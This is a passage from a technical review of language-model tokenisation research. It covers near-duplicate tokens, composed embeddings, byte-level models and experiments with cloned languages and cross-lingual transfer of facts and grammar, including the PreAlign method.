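An ordinary tokeniser could already avoid some duplicates by splitting words further. As *TokSuite* (2025) points out, cutting "dogs" into "dog" and "s" lets a model reuse what it knows about "dog", but the model then has to work out the plural from two tokens. It also has to process a longer text. Reif and colleagues keep one token per word and do the composition inside the embeddings:

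$$e_{\text{walked}} = e_{\text{walk}} + e_{\text{past}}$$

The vector for the past tense is the average difference between the embeddings of the past and base forms, taken over all pairs in the vocabulary such as "walked" and "walk". The score of each possible next word is likewise the sum of one part for the base word and one for the change of form. The marker embedding is a simpler version of this scheme that works only on the input.

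They first tested whether trained models understand such sums. They fed Llama 3 composed embeddings and had it put its internal representations into words. Among words that already had a vocabulary entry, the model recognised 80 per cent of composed capitalised words straight from the embedding and 89 per cent after its early layers. The corresponding figures were 92 and 96 per cent for plural nouns, but only 31 and 45 per cent for derived words such as "walkable".

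Capitalised words without their own vocabulary entry reached 72 and 85 per cent, although the model had never received them as single vectors in training. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) provides related evidence. It uses attention heads that copy literal tokens to isolate the part of Llama 2's activations that holds a word's surface form. In that part, "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" gives "dancing".

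Reif and colleagues then removed about 10,000 entries from Llama 3's vocabulary and replaced them with sums, training only the vectors for the changes of form. The average score on nine tests fell only from 62.9 to 62.1, but some individual scores changed much more. The score on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 66.5 to 58.2, and the score on a shortened common-sense test rose from 61.5 to 68.3.

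The experiment shows that many separately learned entries can be replaced after training. It can't show whether sharing them from the start would reduce the training text needed, because Llama 3 had already learned them separately. A later version of the paper, by Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2026), adds models trained with composed vocabularies from the beginning. It reports that the method frees 10 to 40 per cent of entries with minimal effect on performance. This supports using smaller vocabularies, or covering more languages with a vocabulary of the same size, but it isn't evidence of better data efficiency.

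Reif and colleagues also compared trained models with different vocabularies. Models with 8,000 to 10,000 English words in their vocabularies, such as Llama 2, tended to represent a given change of word form with the same vector for every word. Models with about 40,000, such as Gemma 2, tended to represent each form separately. The models differ in many other ways, but the trend suggests that models share vectors across words less as their vocabularies grow.

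### Reading bytes instead of words

A model that reads single bytes has no near-duplicate entries for words. "Now" and "now" differ only in their first byte and share the tokens for the other two. Schäfer and colleagues suggest such models as a possible way to achieve the saving of up to 10 per cent. But a byte-level model differs from an ordinary one in many ways besides its lack of near-duplicates, and it usually trains less efficiently.

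Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, tried to find out why. They trained byte-level models with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web text and gave them the advantages of ordinary tokens one at a time. An ordinary token in their text covers 4.75 bytes on average, so an ordinary model reads several times more text than a byte-level one for the same compute. When they imitated this by packing four bytes into each position for the first 50,000 training steps, the model overtook the plain byte-level one soon after the packing ended. Telling the model where tokens begin and end also helped noticeably. Adding about 70 million embedding parameters, as many as a vocabulary of 35,000 tokens would need, helped only a little.

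Gigant and colleagues did not test the effect of near-duplicates, so their results don't show how much a byte-level model gains by avoiding them. Any gain is smaller than what the plain byte-level model loses by reading so much less text. Information about where a token starts improved the models even when the researchers withheld it at test time, so Land and Meister's improvement in English and Russian could come largely from marking word boundaries.

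Some newer designs build word vectors from characters before the main model processes them, which avoids most of the extra compute. These designs have matched ordinary models at up to 7 billion parameters and handle altered spelling better. Because they change the whole architecture, these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of near-duplicate tokens either.

### One string in several token sequences

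Large models may have learned to connect different forms without any change to the vocabulary. One way to test this is to feed a model the same text split into different tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) did this with three open models, splitting the text either at random or into single characters. The table gives their percentage accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and on TriviaQA.

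| Model and test | Usual tokens | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 71.7 | 68.0 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 68.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 59.5 | 43.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 70.0 | 69.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 76.6 | 66.8 | 63.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B, TriviaQA | 70.0 | 47.8 | 35.2 |

Qwen lost little, while OLMo fell close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing on MMLU. All three models build on the GPT-4 vocabulary, so the vocabulary alone does not determine how well a model connects different token sequences. Differences in training probably matter more, but it is unclear from this comparison which ones.

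This test is harder than ordinary near-duplication because a model rarely sees a word split into single letters, while both "Now" and "now" are common in training text. A model that handles random splits should have little trouble with capitals, but a model that does poorly on random splits may still connect the ordinary forms.

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) suggests that a model often combines the pieces of a split word into a single internal vector, which can serve as a new vocabulary entry for the word without further training. Words whose pieces the model does not combine this way do not get an entry.

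Models can still treat two token sequences for the same string as different words when they write. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) ran more than 11,000 trials in which open models had to replace words. In some outputs, the model "replaced" a word with the same word made of different tokens, leaving the text unchanged. They call these phantom edits and trace them to eight kinds of tokeniser artefact, including a space that moves from one token to its neighbour.

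None of these tests measures how much extra training text a model needs to learn the connection between two forms. A model can treat the forms alike after trillions of tokens and still have needed more text to learn to do so, as the twin models did. Measuring the extra text requires training a pair of models from scratch, and so far the merging and boundary-marker experiments have done this only with models of 111 million and 298 million parameters.

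## Cloned languages

In the twin experiment, a coin flip determined which of two copies of the vocabulary each token came from, so both copies appeared in the same sentence. In a cloned language, every token in a sequence comes from the same copy, so the two copies never appear together. One document might begin "the₁ cat₁ sat₁" and another "the₂ cat₂ sat₂". The copies are like two languages with the same grammar, facts and word frequencies but different words. Real languages differ in many more ways, so a model that cannot carry over what it learns between cloned languages will probably do no better with real languages that share no vocabulary.

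### Fake English

The idea comes from research on BERT, a Google model that fills gaps in text instead of predicting the next token. Google trained one version on Wikipedia in 104 languages. After learning a task from English examples, that version could often do the same task in another language. Some researchers thought this depended on pieces of words that the languages share, such as numbers and names.

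*Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (K, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that shared pieces of words contributed little to a model's ability to apply in one language what it had learned in another. The researchers created Fake-English by shifting the code number of every character in English Wikipedia by a large constant, so that it shared no characters with any real language. They trained BERT models on pairs of languages, then taught each model in one language to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Tested in Spanish, the model taught in ordinary English scored 72.3 per cent and the one taught in Fake-English scored 70.9. For Hindi, the scores were 60.1 and 59.6. A model taught in Fake-English scored almost as well in English (77.5 per cent) as in Fake-English (78.0).

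Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, copied English at the level of tokens, as later studies do. Their vocabulary had 2,048 entries, so they added 2,048 to every token's number. They trained a very small BERT on an easy-to-read English New Testament and its copy. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how often the closest match for a word or sentence in the other version was its true counterpart.

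The score was 0.70 when both copies contained the same text, but 0.25 when each copy contained a different half of the text. Reversing the word order in one copy reduced the score to 0.01. A much larger BERT scored 0.58, and Dufter and Schütze suggest that a model with more parameters than it needs can learn each language separately.

### Two equal copies

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, tested cloned languages on models that predict the next token. They used the same small model and the same 1.2 billion tokens of English books as the twin experiment, which had the same lead researcher. Perplexity needs no correction here, because the earlier tokens in a sequence show which copy comes next.

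The table also gives the token efficiency of the second copy, which is its data efficiency measured against the text in that copy alone. An efficiency above 1 means the copy gained from text in the other copies.

| Training text | Perplexity, first copy | Perplexity, second copy | Token efficiency, second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English, all of the text | 21.9 | | |
| Ordinary English, half of the text | 25.3 | | |
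| Ordinary English, a tenth of the text | 48.4 | | |
| Two copies, 50% each | 26.1 | 26.1 | 0.89 |
| Two copies, 90% and 10% | 22.5 | 32.8 | 2.08 |
| Ten copies, 10% each | 35.5 | 35.7 | 1.67 |
| Ten copies, 50% in the first and 5.6% in each other | 24.6 | 33.4 | 3.56 |

The model trained on two equal copies of English did worse than an ordinary model trained on half of the text. If what it learned from one copy had carried over perfectly to the other, its perplexity would have been 21.9, the same as for ordinary English. Instead, text in one copy slightly harmed the model's predictions in the other, so two separate models, each trained for half as long, would have done better.

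The efficiency of an even split fell with longer training, from 0.89 to 0.73 with twice as much text and to 0.64 with three times as much. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that limited model capacity matters more in longer runs, and that a model wastes capacity if it represents each copy separately.

### One dominant copy

An uneven split worked much better. When the first copy had 90 per cent of the text, the second reached a perplexity of 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on the second copy's text alone. Matching 32.8 without the first copy would have taken about 250 million tokens, rather than the 120 million in the second copy. Carry-over was still far from complete. By the measure used for twins, one token in the dominant copy was worth about 0.12 tokens in the rare copy, whereas a twin was worth about 0.7.

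The two copies' embeddings and gradients were also more similar when one copy was dominant. At an even split, the embeddings of matching tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.02, about the same as unrelated tokens. With a dominant copy it was 0.28, and higher for frequent tokens. The paper's main text gives this figure for a 90/10 split, but its appendix gives it for 95/5. The gradients for the same passage in the two copies had a similarity of 0.07 at an even split and 0.53 at 90/10. If the gradients are about equally long, a training step on one copy improves the other about 7 per cent as much as it improves the first at an even split, and about half as much at 90/10.

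A plausible reason is that the dominant copy shapes the layers first, and the easiest way to predict the rare copy is then to give its tokens embeddings that work with those layers. With two equal copies, neither shapes the layers first, so the model can develop separate ways of processing each.

The benefit of a dominant copy grew with scale, at least up to models of about 300 million parameters. With 4.8 billion tokens, splitting the text 90/10 between the two copies gave lower perplexity on both than splitting it evenly.

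Schäfer and colleagues used this to improve training on a fixed, evenly divided corpus. In the first half of training, 90 per cent of the text was in the first copy, and in the second half, 90 per cent was in the second. Final perplexity was 26.5 on the first copy and 24.4 on the second, compared with 26.1 on both when the copies were mixed evenly throughout. With three times as much text, the switch improved perplexity on both copies, to 21.5 and 19.3 from 22.2. When training switched completely from one copy to the other, the model forgot the first copy almost entirely, and its perplexity on that copy rose above a billion.

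### From two copies to infinitely many

With ten equal copies, each copy's text was worth 1.7 times as much as the same text on its own, while with two equal copies it was worth less than the same text alone. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that a model of limited size does not have room for ten separate ways of processing English and has to share some of them between copies. Adding copies still makes the model worse overall. Perplexity rose from 21.9 with one copy to 26.1 with two and about 35.6 with ten, because each copy has less text and the sharing makes up only part of the difference.

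In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) found that cloning a language raises a model's loss even when the model trains on far more text than it needs. They trained models of 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters on 131 billion tokens of web text, at least six times the Chinchilla recommendation, with up to eight equal copies. In a model with 14.7 million parameters, two copies raised the final loss by 0.15, four by 0.31 and eight by about 0.4. A model with 41.9 million parameters and eight copies needed five times as many training steps as an ordinary one to reach a loss of 4.5.

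The extra loss appears to arise because the model stores many of the patterns of English twice, which takes up capacity. When Howe and Wingate replaced the second copy with random tokens, the model predicted English as well as a model trained on English alone. Random tokens have almost no patterns to learn, so they take up little capacity. Most of these results come from single runs, and the sequences were only 64 tokens long.

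*Lexinvariant Language Models* (Huang, Zelikman et al., 2023) extends the idea to the equivalent of infinitely many copies, with none seen twice. Its models have no fixed embeddings. Each token gets a new random vector for every sequence and keeps it throughout that sequence, so the model has to infer what tokens mean from how they repeat and combine. The model gives "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" the same probability, because the second phrase is the first with each letter consistently replaced by another.

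Huang and colleagues trained models with 150 million parameters on single characters. After 511 characters of context, perplexity was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. A small added program used the model's estimates of which character stood for which to recover the key, with 99.6 per cent precision by the end of a passage of enciphered English.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap to an ordinary model closed much more slowly, since most tokens never appear twice in a passage of 512. Huang and colleagues also proved a limit on the gap for an ideal model of this kind. The average distance between its predictions and the best possible ones shrinks at least as fast as

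$$\left(\frac{d}{T}\right)^{1/4}$$

apart from constant and logarithmic factors, where d is the size of the vocabulary and T the length of the text. For 128 characters and a text of 512, the expression is 0.7. For 32,000 tokens it is 2.8, but two sets of predictions can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that length.

A model can learn much of a language's structure without any lasting link between a token and its meaning. Because it never sees the same embeddings again, it can't learn each copy of the language separately and has to find rules that work for all of them.

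### Why twins align and clones do not

Twins and two equal clones can be compared closely because the model, text and vocabulary are the same, and each entry occurs about equally often. But the embeddings of twins reached a similarity of about 0.8, while those of clones stayed near zero.

The most likely explanation is that clones lack the shared contexts that draw twins' embeddings together. In cloned languages, "cat₁" appears only among tokens of the first copy and "cat₂" only among tokens of the second, so no sentence provides evidence that the two are used alike.

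Word2vec, the simple program that learns embeddings from neighbouring words, makes the difference clear. It has one list of numbers, u, for each word and another, v, for each neighbour, and it adjusts them so that the product u · v is large for words that occur together. Twins have the same neighbours, so the same u suits both. With clones, the two vocabularies form separate problems (ignoring the random wrong answers that word2vec also trains on). If Q rotates every list in the second copy by the same angle, then

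$$(Qu)\cdot(Qv) = u \cdot v$$

and the predictions do not change. Every rotation of the second copy is equally good, so nothing pulls "cat₂" towards "cat₁". The experiments fit this account. Word2vec aligned twins, but it did not bring the embeddings of clones closer together when one copy became dominant.

A transformer should be more likely to align cloned languages, because both copies pass through the same layers. This was evidently not enough when the training text was split evenly between them. Gaber and colleagues found that matching tokens were not close together, although the two sets of embeddings had a similar structure and a single linear transformation could largely map one onto the other.

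No study appears to have tested this interpretation directly. A direct test would use one model and one corpus and vary how long the text stays in one copy of the vocabulary. The program could choose the copy again after every token, as with twins, or after every 8, 64 or 512 tokens. If shared contexts matter, embedding similarity should fall and the loss should rise steadily as the stretches get longer. A second series could keep each sequence in one copy but write a small share of its tokens in the other, to find how much mixing is enough.

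Shared contexts make it easier for clones to align but are not essential, because clones with a dominant copy align to some extent without ever sharing a context. Putting both copies in one sequence is also not always enough. Howe and Wingate gave models sequences containing the same text twice, first in one copy and then in another. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but with two copies their loss on ordinary text did not improve. With eight copies, it improved once about half of the training text was paired in this way. The two-copy models may have failed to improve because each token still has neighbours only from its own copy, and the model can translate by looking up the matching position in the first half without using similar embeddings for the two copies.

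Mixing single words within sentences, which is closer to the twin experiment, had a clearer effect. In a study described below, replacing 5 per cent of the input words with their clones lowered perplexity on the rarer copy from 21.6 to 19.7.

### Facts and grammar

Perplexity mostly measures general skill with a language. To find out whether a model that reads a fact in one copy can use it in the other, Gaber and colleagues invented 2,048 facts, such as that a spice called Arqous comes from celery stalks. They inserted each fact, in varied wording, into each copy's training text 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times. They then asked multiple-choice questions in both copies and estimated how much one mention in the other copy was worth, as a percentage of a mention in the same copy.

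With two equal copies of English, the measured carry-over from one copy to the other was −2.6 per cent for a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5 per cent for one with 7 billion. These estimates have a random error of several percentage points, so practically nothing carried over in either model. Training both copies on the same background text did not help (−0.1 per cent).

Gaber and colleagues then forced matching tokens to share part of their embeddings.

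| Share of each embedding in common | Value of a mention in the other copy |
|---|---|
| None | −2.6% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 82.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% |

The value rose from almost nothing to most of its maximum between 20 and 50 per cent. The shared entries must also mean the same thing in both copies. When both copies used the same entries but the second assigned them to different words at random, the value was again −2.6 per cent.

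A model can carry a skill between a language and its clone without carrying over facts. This would explain why these results seem to conflict with the BERT experiments, which tested a skill, judging how two sentences relate, and found that learning carried over well between English and Fake-English. *PREALIGN* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports both outcomes in a model trained on 10 billion tokens of English and 100 million of a clone. After learning to judge sentence pairs in English, the model scored 79.8 per cent in English and 74.9 in the clone. On facts it had read only in English, it scored 26.5 per cent in the clone, where guessing among four options gives 25.

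Grammar may also fail to carry over. Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested the rule that a verb agrees with its subject, not the nearest noun, as in "Dogs on the donkey play". They first trained small models on English text that included sentences showing this rule. They then froze the layers and continued training on English text without such sentences, so the models could know the rule only from the first stage. Including those sentences in the first stage raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points when both stages used the same vocabulary, but by only 0.8 when the second stage used a separate copy of it. When the two copies shared just 1,000 tokens, the gain was 5.8 points.

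The frozen layers make this experiment quite different from ordinary training on a mixture of copies. The gains were also small in absolute terms, since the best model reached only about 61 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing.

### Aligning the copies before training

If a model does not find the match between two copies, developers can supply it at the start. Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens in every copy the same random starting embedding, then let the embeddings change freely. This removed the penalty for having several copies. Ordinary training can therefore stay close to a solution that shares everything, but it does not find that solution from separate random starting points.

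Gaber and colleagues found that the same method was less complete for facts. When matching tokens started with identical embeddings, a mention in the other copy was worth 78.6 per cent of a mention in the same copy, compared with 99.0 per cent when the embeddings were tied almost completely. Training gradually made the embeddings of matching tokens diverge.

Real languages have no exact match between tokens, so Li and colleagues developed a method, PreAlign, that can start from a list of translations. It has two parts:

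- Before the main training, the program adjusts the model so that a word and its translation produce similar numbers at every layer, and unrelated words produce different ones. This takes about 500 steps, compared with about 24,000 for the main training.
- During the main training, it replaces 5 per cent of the input words with their translations, which keeps the two languages aligned. The model never has to predict a replaced word, so it rarely mixes languages when it writes.

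The first test of the method used English and its clone, with a model of about 150 million parameters. Unless the table lists different amounts, the model was trained on 10 billion tokens of English and 100 million of the clone.

| Training | Perplexity on the clone | Facts learned in English, tested in the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Clone text only, 100 million tokens | 47.2 | not tested |
| Both languages, ordinary training | 21.6 | 26.5% |
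| With replaced words | 19.7 | 30.2% |
| With early alignment | 17.1 | 85.7% |
| With both (PreAlign) | 16.5 | 90.3% |
| Clone text only, 10 billion tokens | 16.2 | not tested |

With PreAlign, the model predicted the cloned language almost as well as if it had read 100 times as much text in it. The gain on facts was also large, but its exact size is uncertain because the paper's text reports a rise from 27.7 to 64.6 per cent, which differs from the table.

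Alignment has to come early. When Li and colleagues aligned the words after the main training, perplexity was 19.7 and the score on facts was only 28.4 per cent. By then the model had already learned the English facts in a form that does not carry over to the clone. The method does not need a complete dictionary. Aligning only the most frequent quarter of the words gave a perplexity of 17.0 and a score of 80.2 per cent on facts.

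### From clones to real languages

The benefit of a dominant language is much less clear for real languages. When Schäfer and colleagues repeated their experiments with English and French, an even split was again worse than separate training. With separate vocabularies, token efficiency was 0.85 for English and 0.82 for French. When French made up a tenth of the text, its efficiency rose to 1.05, or to 1.27 if the two languages shared the tokens they had in common. Both figures are well below the 2.08 for clones, and the efficiency fell below 1 with longer training.

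Making one language dominant also showed no sign of bringing English and French closer together. With separate vocabularies, the gradients for translated passages had a similarity of 0.04 at an even split and 0.05 at 90/10. Switching the dominant language halfway through training did not help either. With twice the usual text, it gave a perplexity of 26.1 on English and 17.1 on French, compared with 23.0 and 16.9 for an even mixture. Small models may rely mostly on surface patterns, which clones share and real languages do not. This explanation fits the finding that translations produce more similar gradients in more capable models.

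Early alignment carried over better. Li and colleagues tried PreAlign on Chinese, German, Arabic and Russian with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. At the largest size, PreAlign raised the score on facts learned in English and tested in Chinese from 49.6 to 71.1 per cent, and lowered perplexity on Chinese from 62.2 to 58.0.

Larger models did better on these facts even without alignment. In Chinese, the score under ordinary training rose from 26.2 per cent at 150 million parameters to 49.6 per cent at 1.3 billion. Gaber and colleagues found that size had a much smaller effect. Between English and Arabic, the value of a mention in the other language was 0.9 per cent at 360 million parameters and 5.9 per cent at 7 billion. They attribute the difference between the two findings to the measures used. A larger model learns all facts better, which raises its score in the second language even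 if the share that carries over stays the same.

They also tested whether separate vocabularies are the main obstacle between real languages. They used a dictionary to replace each Arabic word with an English one, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. This raised the value of a mention in the other language from 0.9 to 12.6 per cent, and from 1.9 to 23.3 per cent when they did the same for English and Russian. Shuffling the Arabic dictionary reduced the value to 3.0 per cent, so the gain depended on matching meanings. Even with a common vocabulary, more than three quarters of the value of a mention was lost between real languages. Some of that loss probably comes from errors in the word-by-word dictionary, and the rest from differences between the languages, which cloned languages don't have.
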